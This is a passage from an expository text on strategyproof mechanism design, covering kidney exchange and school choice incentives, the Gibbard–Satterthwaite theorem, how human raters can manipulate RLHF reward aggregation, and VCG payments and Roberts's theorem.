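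- **If the patient is from hospital 2:** it can withhold pairs 2 and 3 and swap them itself. The exchange matches 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and all three of its patients receive a kidney.

A rule that always maximises transplants must therefore give one of the hospitals a reason to hide pairs. To remove that reason, the exchange would have to pass up a swap when the pairs are missing, so in the first case it could make only one of the two available swaps. This means no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than half the maximum number of transplants unless it uses chance. If it does, the limit is three quarters on average.

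*Mix and Match* presents a randomized strategyproof rule that guarantees, on average, at least half the maximum possible number of transplants. A coin flip puts each hospital in one of two groups. The rule considers only sets of swaps that match as many patient-donor pairs as possible within each hospital, and it forbids swaps between hospitals in the same group. It then picks the remaining set with the most transplants. Hospitals never gain by hiding pairs, but the rule gives up many useful swaps.

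These are worst-case limits, and typical losses are smaller. Ashlagi and Roth simulate 16 hospitals with ten pairs each on average. If every hospital enters all its pairs, the exchange can arrange at most 88.8 transplants. If every hospital first matches whatever it can internally, the total falls to 76.9, a loss of about 13%. The exchange could instead promise each hospital at least as many transplants as it could carry out alone. In the simulation, this would reduce the maximum by less than one transplant, but hospitals can still gain by holding back an easy-to-match pair.

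Blood types make some pairs much easier to match than others. Type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, while type O patients can receive only from type O donors. An A–O pair, with a type A patient and a type O donor, therefore offers a kidney in greater demand than the one it needs. O–A pairs are in the reverse position, and many never find a match.

To get hospitals to enter their A–O pairs, Ashlagi and Roth propose giving a hospital's O–A pairs a better chance of a match when it enters an A–O pair. In their example, a hospital with one A–O pair and two O–A pairs expects 2.60 transplants if it enters all three and 2.53 if it withholds the A–O pair. The guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because honesty is only approximately the best policy, and only if the other hospitals are honest, the pool is large, and no hospital has too many pairs.

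Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, studied how hospitals behave by combining records of American kidney transplants from 2008 to 2014 with data from the three largest exchange platforms. They found that 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside those platforms. In these transplants, 22.8% of type O donors gave to patients of other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the largest platform. Highly sensitised patients, who are hard to match for reasons other than blood type, account for almost none of the 22.8%.

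A hospital with two A–O pairs that can swap with each other has an incentive to keep them off the platform. It can carry out two transplants itself, but if it enters both pairs, each patient has about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital expects only 1.6 transplants. Yet in a simple model, entering the two pairs would make four transplants possible across the platform, since each could swap with an O–A pair that would otherwise go unmatched. Agarwal and colleagues' more realistic estimate is just under three.

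Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fixing the market's problems would add between 240 and 500 transplants a year, when the country was performing about 800. Only part of this loss comes from hospitals manipulating the matching rule. Hospitals also bear most of the cost of taking part but receive only a fraction of the benefit, and many don't join a national platform at all. The researchers therefore recommend better rewards for entering valuable pairs and reforms to how hospitals are reimbursed, or else a mandate to participate.

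### Families who care about classmates

A pupil who cares about classmates as well as the school may have no fixed ranking of schools to report. Suppose pupils 1 and 2 are friends who want above all to be together, but pupil 1 would otherwise choose school A and pupil 2 would choose school B. Both schools have plenty of room, so deferred acceptance gives each pupil the school they rank first. Pupil 1's best report is therefore to rank first whichever school pupil 2 ranks first, which means pupil 1 has to guess what pupil 2 will do. Strategyproofness is meant to make such guessing unnecessary.

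There may also be no stable assignment. Suppose two schools each have room for both pupils, and pupil 1 wants to be with pupil 2, but pupil 2 wants to get away from pupil 1. If they are at the same school, pupil 2 would rather take a free place at the other. If they are at different schools, pupil 1 would rather take a free place at pupil 2's school. This covers all four possible assignments, so none is stable.

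Something similar can happen if families judge schools by last year's intake. In this version, 1 and 2 are groups of families with new children each year. Group 1 applies to the school group 2 attended last year, and group 2 avoids the school group 1 attended. If both groups start at A, group 2 moves to B, group 1 follows it there, group 2 goes back to A, and group 1 follows again, so the cycle repeats every four years. Every family gets the school it asks for each year, but group 1 fails to join group 2 in two of the four years, and group 2 fails to avoid group 1 in the other two.

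The clearinghouse could instead ask pupils to rank complete assignments, of which there are four with two pupils and two schools. If pupils could rank these in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply just as it does in a vote. Each pupil would still receive a separate place, but the whole assignment would be a public outcome because each pupil could also care where the other goes.

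These problems ease if every pupil cares more about which school they attend than about who attends with them. Each pupil then has a fixed ranking of schools again. As with the three assistants, pupils still can't gain by lying under top trading cycles, but under deferred acceptance a pupil may still gain from a lie that helps a friend.

### Misreporting with nothing to gain

People may misreport their preferences even when telling the truth is their best strategy. Economists test this in the lab by asking subjects to rank invented schools and paying them according to the place they get. The payments determine each subject's true ranking, so the experimenters can compare it with the one they submitted.

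In *School choice*, Chen and Sönmez (2006) ran an experiment comparing deferred acceptance and top trading cycles with the rule that Boston's public schools used until 2005. The Boston rule first fills each school with pupils who ranked it first, and these places are final. A pupil rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice full, even if they had high priority there. Pupils can therefore do better by ranking a safer school first. Subjects often misreported their preferences under the Boston rule, which was significantly less efficient than the two strategyproof rules.

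It is less clear which of the two strategyproof rules performs better. Chen and Sönmez (2006) reported that deferred acceptance did better than top trading cycles, contrary to theory, and published a corrigendum in 2011. *School choice under complete information* (Chen, Liang and Sönmez, 2016) reused the 2006 set-up but gave subjects complete information. In that experiment, top trading cycles did better on truth-telling and efficiency, while deferred acceptance produced more stable assignments.

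Honesty is a best strategy under both rules, so there would have been no gap in truth-telling if all the subjects had understood this and acted on it. At least some of them must have misreported under deferred acceptance, even though they could not gain from it. The experiments can't show how often families do the same when a child's real school is at stake, since families may take more care but may also follow bad advice.

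A clearinghouse's own rules can give pupils a reason to misreport. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof only if pupils can list every school they would accept. If the form has room for three schools and a pupil's three favourites are all popular, listing them honestly may leave the pupil without a place. In *Constrained School Choice*, a 2010 laboratory study, Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn found that more subjects misreported when lists were short, mostly by including a safe school. This is a sensible response to a rule that is no longer strategyproof, rather than a misunderstanding of the rule.

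A pupil who misreports by leaving out a school gets the same place as before if that school would have rejected them anyway. If it would have admitted them, they lose a place they wanted, perhaps to someone with lower priority. The assignment then looks stable under the submitted lists but isn't stable under pupils' true preferences.

A school office uses families' lists only to assign places, so it can ignore omissions that don't change the assignment. Anyone who reads the lists as evidence of what families want will be misled by these omissions as well as the harmful ones. Developers who train a reward model on raters' comparisons have the same problem, because they treat the comparisons as evidence of what raters want.

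### Who sets the priorities

Suppose a popular school has one place left and two applicants who both rank it first. One lives next door, and the other has a sister at the school. Neither family can do better than to rank schools honestly. Which child gets in depends on whether siblings or neighbours have priority, and neither family can change that order by what it writes on the form.

The strategyproofness theorem assumes a fixed priority rule. Choosing that rule is a collective decision, because the same rule applies to every family. If the city asked families to rank three or more possible rules in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to that choice. Families might then have a reason to lie about which rule they prefer, even if they had no reason to lie about which schools they prefer.

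Kidney exchanges face the same kind of choice when there are more patients than they can match. In the United States, a committee has set the weights that favour some patients over others, based on factors such as whether a patient has previously donated an organ. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to derive such weights from public opinion.

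The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient characteristics an allocation policy should and should not consider. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They reduced each to two options: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get a single kidney in each. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of their comparisons, and the older heavy drinker with a history of cancer won 6.4%.

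Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, as in RLHF. In their version, a profile with score p is chosen over one with score q with probability p / (p + q). The top profile scored 1, and the next, a young patient who rarely drank but had a history of cancer, scored 0.24. The model therefore predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first over the second. A large gap in scores can mean that nearly everyone has the same slight preference, so it doesn't follow that saving the first patient is four times as important.

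Partly for this reason, the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. It would never pass over two low-scoring patients to match one with a high score, because the survey had not covered such trade-offs.

Even as tie-breakers, the scores strongly affected which patients were matched. In simulations covering five years of daily matching, the exchange matched about 62% of pairs with or without them. It matched patients of every profile at about the same rate without the scores, but using them made it match patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as O–A pairs. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in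 the same order changed little, so the ranking of the profiles mattered far more than the size of the gaps between scores.

A kidney goes to one patient, but the ranking of patient profiles affects everyone in the pool, and the method for choosing that ranking is not strategyproof. Since respondents judged every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank profiles by how many comparisons they won, which is the Borda rule again. A respondent who wanted older patients with healthy habits to rank above young heavy drinkers could choose against the young drinkers in every comparison, even when they preferred them to the alternative. One of the 289 respondents could change a profile's share of wins by only about a third of a percentage point, and most gaps between profiles were several points wide, but an organised group could change the shares by more.

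The weights also give patients something new to lie about. A hospital can verify a patient's age, but it may have to take the patient's word for how much they used to drink. A patient who knows that heavy drinkers come last has a reason to say they drank less than they did.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to have a say, but admit that the right mix isn't clear. Medical training, for instance, may not help anyone decide how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Conitzer and colleagues raise the same issue for RLHF. They suggest that developers could recruit a representative sample of the people a system affects, or let those people elect representatives or delegate their say to others. The people affected may also disagree about which option to use, and someone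 has to choose one before rating can start.

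## Why the guarantee fails when everyone gets the same outcome

When each rater received a separate assistant, the raters were protected because different raters could get different assistants and each was indifferent between all allocations that gave that rater the same assistant. If F, C, R and S are instead behaviours of one shared model, all the raters get the same behaviour, and a rater may hold any of the 24 strict rankings of the four. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently worked out which strategyproof rules remain in this situation.

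### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose a finite group of participants report their rankings and a rule selects one outcome for all of them. The theorem has four conditions:

- The rule is deterministic, so the same reports always lead to the same outcome.
- At least three outcomes are attainable, meaning that each of them results from some set of reports.
- The preference domain is universal, so each participant may hold any strict ranking of the outcomes.
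- The rule is strategyproof.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed participant always gets their favourite attainable outcome. The converse also holds, because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else can affect the outcome. *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (2013) therefore states the theorem as an equivalence.

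If any one of the first three conditions is dropped, other strategyproof rules become possible. With only two attainable outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof. A developer could limit the outcomes to two by collecting full rankings of F, C, R and S but using only the comparison between F and C. The model would then never redirect a user, even if every rater ranked R first. A rule that uses chance can be strategyproof if it picks a rater at random and follows that person's ranking. If raters can hold only certain rankings, some rules that are manipulable in general become strategyproof.

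Asking for numerical scores instead of rankings does not help. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) points out that the theorem also covers rules that use scores, and the menu test shows why. Under a strategyproof rule, each rater gets their favourite item from a menu they can't change, and only the order of their scores determines which item that is. If one rater changes their scores but keeps the order, their outcome stays the same, and because all raters share one outcome, it stays the same for everyone. Repeating this for each rater in turn shows that only the order of each rater's scores can affect the outcome.

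### A proof for two raters

The proof for two raters uses rater 2's menu, which depends only on rater 1's report. This menu contains either only rater 1's favourite outcome or every attainable outcome.

**If both raters rank x first, the outcome is x.** Since x is attainable, some pair of reports produces it. If we replace rater 1's report with any ranking that puts x first, the outcome must still be x, because otherwise a rater who really held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. The same argument applies when we then replace rater 2's report with any ranking that puts x first. So rater 1's reported favourite is always on rater 2's menu, because rater 2 can get it by ranking it first too.

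**Rater 2's menu can't contain only some of the outcomes besides rater 1's first choice.** Suppose rater 1 submits a ranking P with x first, and rater 2's menu then contains x and another outcome y, but not z. Let Q be a ranking that starts x, z, y.

First, let rater 2 report z, y, x and then the rest. If rater 1 reports P, the outcome is y, because z is not on rater 2's menu. If rater 1 reports Q, the outcome can't be x, because a rater 1 who truly held P would then report Q to get x instead of y. It also can't be anything that Q ranks below z, because a rater 1 who truly held Q could get z by ranking it first, as rater 2 does. The outcome must therefore be z, so z is on rater 2's menu when rater 1 reports Q.

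Now let rater 2 report z first and x second. If rater 1 reports Q, the outcome is z. If rater 1 reports P, z is unavailable and the outcome is x. A rater 1 whose true preference is Q would prefer x to z, and so would gain by reporting P. This contradicts strategyproofness, so no such menu exists.

**Rater 2's menu is of the same kind whatever rater 1 reports.** Suppose some report by rater 1 leaves rater 2 with only {x}. Let y be any other outcome, and suppose rater 1's honest ranking starts y, x. If reporting that ranking left rater 2 with the full menu, rater 2 could choose rater 1's last choice, and rater 1 would have done better with the report that forces x. The honest ranking must therefore leave only {y}. So rater 1 can force any outcome, and no honest ranking of theirs can leave rater 2 free to choose rater 1's last choice.

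Rater 2's menu either always contains only rater 1's favourite, which makes rater 1 the dictator, or always contains every outcome, which makes rater 2 the dictator. The result extends to larger groups by induction on the number of raters, starting from the fact that a rule for three raters becomes a rule for two if two of them always submit the same ranking.

The proof relies on the universal domain whenever it gives a rater a convenient ranking, such as Q for rater 1. With private assignments, nobody can hold a strict ranking of all the allocations, so the proof fails at its first step.

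### How reward fitting counts votes

Fitting a single reward to everyone's comparisons is deterministic once the data are fixed, can rank any of the four behaviours first, and has no dictator. The theorem therefore implies that some rater will sometimes gain by lying. The fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, and knowing why helps show which lies work. Halpern and colleagues explain this ranking with a short argument based on the condition for a best fit.

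Take two responses y and z, and let d = r(y) − r(z) be the gap between their scores. P is the share of raters who prefer y. The Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is

−P · log σ(d) − (1 − P) · log σ(−d).

If we raise d slightly, the loss changes at the rate σ(d) − P, which is the predicted share minus the actual share. Raising r(y) changes the gap between y and each of its rivals at once. At the best fit, these effects must cancel out, so when all pairs are equally common,

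sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over rivals z of P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is the average number of wins that raters give y, which is its Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals. The left-hand side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for y. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins against the same field, so it must also have more actual wins. (Adding a tied comparison of each response with itself to both sides makes the field exactly the same.)

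The best fit therefore has to match each response's total number of wins, but not the result of each comparison. Rater 3 exploits this in the sedative example by reporting C, R, S, F instead of C, F, R, S, which cuts F's total from 8 points to 6 and leaves C's at 7.

With rater 3's false report included, the equations have a finite solution, in which C's reward is about 0.44 higher than F's. The table compares C's actual results with those this fitted reward predicts.

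| C's rival | Share of raters who mark C as better | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| F | 33% | 61% |
| R | 100% | 78% |
| S | 100% | 94% |
| Average number of wins | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Rater 3 told the truth about F and C, and two out of three raters marked F as better than C. The reward model still predicts that most people prefer C to F. It underestimates how often C beats R and S, and offsets this by overestimating how often C beats F.

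The false report can change the policy a lot. With β = 10, training would have multiplied the odds of F against C by about a thousand, but the false report makes it multiply the odds of C against F by about 85 instead.

Rater 3 needs both lies, because moving F below R but not below S would only produce a tie at 7 points. The lies lower F's score without raising C's, which helps rater 3 because training then concentrates on whichever response scores highest. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that instead chooses each response in a pair with its fitted probability. In their linear setting, pooled RLHF is strategyproof if the labels contain no noise and the model faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training.

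### One liar among many raters

Some newer methods fit a separate reward for each rater before combining them, which avoids treating disagreement as noise. Raters still have an incentive to lie, as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows for two such methods. Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the policy with the highest average reward across raters, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater.

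In the model, each response has a list of numerical features, and each rater has a weight for every feature. The rater's reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. A rater lies by labeling comparisons as someone with different weights would. The examples assume unlimited data, so the methods learn the reported weights exactly.

Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Rater 1 pretends to have a weight of −1 on the second feature.

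| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1's claimed reward | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the false claim | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses *a* if both raters are honest and *b* if rater 1 lies, so the lie raises rater 1's reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if rater 2 gives both features a weight of 1/2. MaxMin-RLHF then chooses *a* if both raters are honest, which gives each of them 1/2. If rater 1 lies, *a* appears to give rater 1 nothing, so the method chooses *b*.

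The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't explain this failure, because it applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, and here there are only two responses. A rule that chose b only if both raters preferred it would be strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare fails because its choice depends on how strongly raters say they prefer a response. Each rater can switch the outcome by changing the strength they report, so both have the menu {a, b}, and they prefer different responses.

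A second example shows how much damage one rater can do. Suppose there are eleven raters. Response a is worth about 1 to each of raters 2 to 11 and nothing to rater 1. Response b is worth 0.01 to rater 1 and nothing to anyone else. Response b also has much more of a third feature, which no rater cares about. Rater 1 pretends to care only about this feature, with a weight of 10.

With suitable feature values, the claimed total is 9.9995 for b and 9.9990 for a, so Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses b. Rater 1 gains 0.01, but the true total falls from about 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the remaining welfare can be arbitrarily small.

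A rater comparing pairs of responses can exaggerate their stakes, and so claim a weight of 10, by always choosing the response they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater whose rewards for two responses differ by 1 chooses the better one only about 73% of the time, while a rater whose rewards differ by 10 almost always does.

The example depends on how far the method lets raters exaggerate. The rule caps the overall size of each rater's weights at 10, but the ten honest raters have weights of size 1, so rater 1 can appear to care as much as all of them together. If the cap were 1, rater 1 could shift the comparison between a and b by at most about 1.4, which is far too little to outweigh ten people. This cap would prevent the extreme loss, but it wouldn't make the method strategyproof. In the two-rater example, rater 1 could still succeed with a smaller lie, such as weights of 0.6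 and −0.8, which have an overall size of 1. The claimed totals would then be 0.4 for a and 0.45 for b.

### What a strategyproof method can guarantee

Any method that removes the incentive to lie is limited in how well it can be guaranteed to serve the raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable utilitarian welfare. With a thousand raters, that would be a tenth of a percent.

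The proof turns a vote into an RLHF problem. Each alternative in the vote becomes a response, and each response gets a feature that equals 1 for that response and 0 for all others. A rater's weights are then their rewards for the individual responses, so a rater can rank the responses in any order. This restores the universal domain that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem requires.

The proof then assigns a fixed set of rewards to every ranking. If there are m responses, the first choice is worth 1, the second is worth 1 − δ, and any lower choice, in place j, is worth δ(m − j), where δ is a tiny number. If δ is 0.01, a rater who ranks the behaviours F, C, R, S gets 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0 from them. The corresponding voting rule takes a set of rankings, looks up their rewards, runs the RLHF method on those rewards, and selects the response the method produces. If nobody can gain by lying to the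 RLHF method, nobody can gain by lying to the voting rule.

For a deterministic method, there are two cases.

If the method can only ever produce two of the responses, consider raters who all rank two other responses at the top. Everyone then gets close to nothing, although a reward of 1 each was available. This argument needs at least four responses. (The appendix states the condition as k ≥ 4, but k is the number of raters, and it is the number of responses that matters.)

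By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that can produce three or more responses must have a dictator. Suppose the dictator is rater 1, who ranks the responses F, C, R, S, while raters 2 and 3 both rank them C, R, S, F. The method then picks F, which is worth 1 to rater 1 and nothing to the others. C would be worth 0.99 to rater 1 and 1 to each of the others, for a total of 2.99. As δ, the gap between rater 1's values for F and C, shrinks to zero, the dictatorship's share of the best total approaches one third, or 1/k with k raters.

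If each of the k raters has rewards that run from 0 to 1, a dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible total reward, because the dictator gets 1 and the total can't exceed k. The 1/k bound is therefore exact for deterministic methods with rewards on this scale.

The severe loss under a dictator is still a worst case, as Kleine Buening and colleagues state in their published abstract. In the original sedative example, the same rewards give F a total of 2.99 and C a total of 2.98, so any of the three raters could be the dictator with almost no loss of total reward. The loss is severe only if nearly everyone else dislikes the dictator's favourite and there is an alternative that everyone would have liked.

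The bound also requires that participants be free to hold any ranking. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound with a median-based algorithm that is approximately strategyproof when the features have a more convenient structure.

### Whether randomness escapes the bound

Language models usually sample their responses, so a bound that covered only deterministic policies would leave out most practical cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues say their bound also covers randomised policies, but the proof in their appendix doesn't fully establish this.

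It relies on a later result by Gibbard. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) gives the 1977 version, in which every strategyproof randomised voting rule is a lottery, with fixed probabilities, over "unilateral" and "duple" rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one person's ranking, and a duple rule always selects from a fixed pair of options. The appendix refers to dictatorial rules instead of unilateral ones, which is too narrow. As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note, a rule that tosses a coin between one fixed voter's top two choices is unilateral and strategyproof but not dictatorial.

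In the appendix's profile, every rater has a different first choice but the same second choice, b. Choosing b is worth almost 1 to each of the k raters, or nearly k in total, while any other response is worth about 1 in total. A dictatorship never chooses b, but the coin toss chooses it half the time and so reaches about half of the best total, however many raters there are.

A different profile repairs the argument for rules that use only rankings. Suppose each rater has j − 1 favourites that nobody else likes, followed by b in place j, and all j responses are worth nearly 1 to that rater. Consider a unilateral rule that treats all responses alike. It can't give a lower place a better chance than a higher one, or the rater would swap the two responses in their report. It therefore selects b with a probability of at most 1/j. Duple rules rarely select b either if there are many responses.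 As j and the number of responses grow, the guarantee falls towards 1/k. (Assuming that the rule treats responses alike costs nothing, because renaming the responses at random produces such a rule without making its worst case any worse.)

The repaired argument needs many responses, and without them the bound is false. Suppose the developer ignores the raters and picks one of m responses uniformly at random. Nobody can gain by lying, and if no rewards are negative, the expected total is at least 1/m of the best possible. With four responses and a thousand raters, this guarantees a quarter of the best total, while the bound would allow at most 0.1%. The method is impractical, but it shows that the number of raters alone does not determine what a randomised method can guarantee.

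Another problem is that RLHF methods can use the strength of preferences as well as their order. Strength matters in lotteries because it affects whether someone would rather have their second choice for sure or an even chance of their first or third. Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires honest voting to be the best strategy for every set of utilities that fits a voter's ranking. The mapping from votes to RLHF uses only one set of rewards per ranking, so the resulting voting rule may not meet this requirement, even if the RLHF method is strategyproof.

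Gibbard's 1978 follow-up, which the appendix cites, deals with strength of preference, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen explain that it applies only when people choose from a finite set of strategies, not when a rule asks them for their utilities directly. The strongest limit they could prove for all truthful rules that ask for utilities is that none can guarantee 94% of the best welfare, which is far weaker than 1/k. The bound therefore holds for deterministic methods, but the appendix doesn't prove it for randomised methods that use strength of preference.

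### What follows from a profitable lie

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any deterministic, non-dictatorial rule with three or more attainable outcomes and a universal domain has at least one profile in which someone can gain by lying. It does not establish how many such profiles there are. In the sedative example, if raters 1 and 2 both report F, C, R, S and ties go to F, rater 3 has a reason to lie under 10 of their 24 possible true rankings. Another rule might have only one such profile among millions.

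The theorem also doesn't imply that a profitable lie is easy to find. Rater 3 needs to know that C is close behind F and that R is too far behind to win. Suppose rater 3 is wrong about rater 2, who actually ranks the options R, F, S, C. If rater 3 reports honestly, F wins with 7 points, and C and R get 5 each. If rater 3 reports C, R, S, F, then R wins with 6 points, and F and C get 5 each. The lie was meant to make C win instead of F, but it makes R win, which rater 3 likes less than either. Raters who see only a few sampled pairs and none of the other raters' labels could easily make this mistake.

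A successful lie may do no harm overall. Suppose raters 1 and 2 value F at 1 and C at 0.9, while rater 3 values C at 1 and F at 0.2. The total is 2.2 for F and 2.8 for C, so rater 3's original lie raises utilitarian welfare. Borda scores don't measure how strongly raters prefer one outcome to another, and in this case the lie happens to correct for that.

The outcome can be much worse if everyone lies. Raters 1 and 2 might expect rater 3 to put F last and respond by putting C last. If only one of them reports F, R, S, C, F wins with 6 points to 5 each for C and R. If both do, F and R tie for first with 6 points each. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the model could end up redirecting the user, although all three raters would rather have it answer, with or without caveats.

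## What payments would do, and what can replace them

In the earlier examples, a rater who exaggerated how much they cared got extra influence for free. If the developer could charge for influence, it could give strong preferences more weight than weak ones without rewarding exaggeration. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would no longer apply, because each rater would care about their own payment as well as the shared outcome.

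### Charging for the loss imposed on others

Suppose the developer is choosing between answering fully (F) and answering with caveats (C), and the raters can value each behaviour in dollars. Rater 1 values F at 10 and C at 4, rater 2 values them at 8 and 5, and rater 3 at 0 and 12. Two of the three prefer F, but C is worth 21 in total and F only 18. If the developer asked for these values and picked the higher total, rater 1 could claim that F is worth 14, and F would win by 22 to 21.

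The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule also picks the higher total, but it charges each person for the loss their report causes the others. It grew out of work by William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, which Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates to 1961–1973. Let vⱼ(x) be the value that person j reports for outcome x, and let x* be the winning outcome. Person i pays

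(the highest total of vⱼ(x) that any outcome x gives the others) − (the others' total at x*).

Without rater 3, F would win by 18 to 9. Rater 3's report makes C win instead, which leaves the other two raters with 9 instead of 18, so rater 3 pays 9. C would still win by 17 to 8 without rater 1 and by 16 to 10 without rater 2, so those two pay nothing.

Each rater faces a price for each behaviour, and the prices depend only on what the other two raters report.

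| | F: value − price | C: value − price | Better deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | C |
| Rater 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 0 = 5 | C |
| Rater 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 12 − 9 = 3 | C |

All three raters like C best at their own prices, so the rule passes the menu test. Without prices, raters 1 and 3 wanted different items from the same menu, so no single outcome could satisfy both. Rater 1 can make F win by claiming 14, but would pay 9 and end up with 1 instead of 4. Rater 3 can't lower the price of C by understating its value, because any claim above 9 leaves the price at 9, and any claim below 9 makes F win.

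The general proof is short. After paying, person i has

(i's true value for x* + the others' reported total at x*) − (the others' highest possible total).

Person i can't affect the last term. If i reports honestly, the rule picks x* to maximize the first bracket, so no lie can make it larger.

### Roberts's theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that payments add only one family of rules when people may hold any values. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, call his theorem the counterpart of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's and state it precisely. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, but finitely many, and each of them wins for some set of reports. People may attach any numbers to the alternatives, and everyone's utility is their value minus their payment. If some payments make a deterministic choice rule strategyproof, then there are weights λᵢ, none negative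 and not all zero, and constants κ(x), such that the rule always picks an x that maximises

Σ λᵢ vᵢ(x) − κ(x).

Economists call these rules *affine maximisers*, and Dobzinski and Nisan describe them as weighted variants of VCG in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*. The designer can give some people more weight than others and can handicap some alternatives. In the example, F would win by 18 to 17 if C had a handicap of 4. The designer can still create a dictatorship by giving one person all the weight, but no longer has to.

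The theorem also rules out some attractive goals, such as picking the best alternative for the worst-off person, which MaxMin-RLHF does. A rule with this goal is not an affine maximiser, so no payment scheme can make it strategyproof if values can be any numbers. Adding 10 to all of one person's values can change who is worst off, and therefore which alternative wins, even though that person would make the same trades between alternatives and money as before.

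Developers often rescale rewards to a fixed range, and then the theorem can fail. Mishra and Sen repeat an example with two people, three alternatives and values between 0 and 1. The rule usually picks the alternative with the highest total value, with a handicap on alternative a. But it always picks c when person 1 values c at least 0.5 above b and person 2 values c at least 0.5 below b. Payments can make this rule strategyproof even though it isn't an affine maximiser. Mishra and Sen show that if a rule must treat all alternatives alike, payments can make it strategyproof only if it maximises a weighted sum of values, even when each person's values lie in a bounded open interval.

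*Implementation and Aggregation in Restricted Domains* corrects the theorem's converse by adding that an affine maximiser must also break ties in a suitable way to be strategyproof. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between just F and C. *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments* treats that case separately and, under a mild condition, finds a broader class of rules. The class has to be broader because a majority vote is strategyproof without payments, even though it ignores how much people care.

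Matching rules such as top trading cycles are strategyproof without payments or a dictator because each participant gets their own part of the outcome. Payments would add an individual part to the outcome when everyone shares one policy.

### Why charging raters is a poor fit

Payments make influence depend on how much money people have. If rater 3 has only 5 dollars, they can't pay the price of 9 dollars. A rule that counts C as worth only 5 dollars to rater 3 would pick F by 18 to 14, even though rater 3 wants caveats as much as before.

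*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) shows that the problem is worse with three or more alternatives. VCG assumes that utility is *quasi-linear*, meaning value minus payment, but budgets, wealth effects and risk aversion can all break this assumption. A non-dictatorial rule still requires a slightly weaker condition, which is that the extra amount someone would pay to get *a* instead of *b* does not depend on how much they are already paying for *b*. This condition may fail for someone who finds each additional dollar harder to give up.

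Ma and colleagues start with all quasi-linear preferences and add a single type of preference that violates the condition. They look for deterministic, strategyproof rules under which every alternative can win, nobody ends up worse off than if they got their least favourite alternative for free, and the designer never pays anyone. The only such rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person chooses from a fixed price list. This result doesn't apply to the two-option example, because with only two alternatives every preference Ma and colleagues consider meets the condition.

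The money also has to go to someone outside the group of raters. Suppose the developer divided rater 3's payment of 9 equally between raters 1 and 2. Rater 1 could then claim that F is worth 12 instead of 10. C would still win, by 21 to 20, but rater 3 would owe 11, and rater 1's share would rise from 4.50 to 5.50. If the developer keeps the money instead, it earns more when raters disagree sharply, which gives it an incentive to choose raters and questions that produce disagreement.

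Raters can manipulate the rule by coordinating their reports. If raters 1 and 2 both claim that F is worth 20, F wins by 40 to 21. F would also win if either one of them were removed, so neither pays anything, and both get the behaviour they prefer. Rater 1 could achieve the same result alone with a second account. *Aggregation* lists collusion and fake identities among VCG's weaknesses, and both are easy to imagine on a crowdwork platform.

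Finally, raters work for money and won't expect to be charged. The developer could pay everyone a flat fee and deduct the charges from it, since a fixed sum doesn't change anyone's incentives. But raters who never use the model could honestly value both F and C at zero and collect the fee, and the developer would learn nothing about which answer is better for users.

### Organisations that share a model

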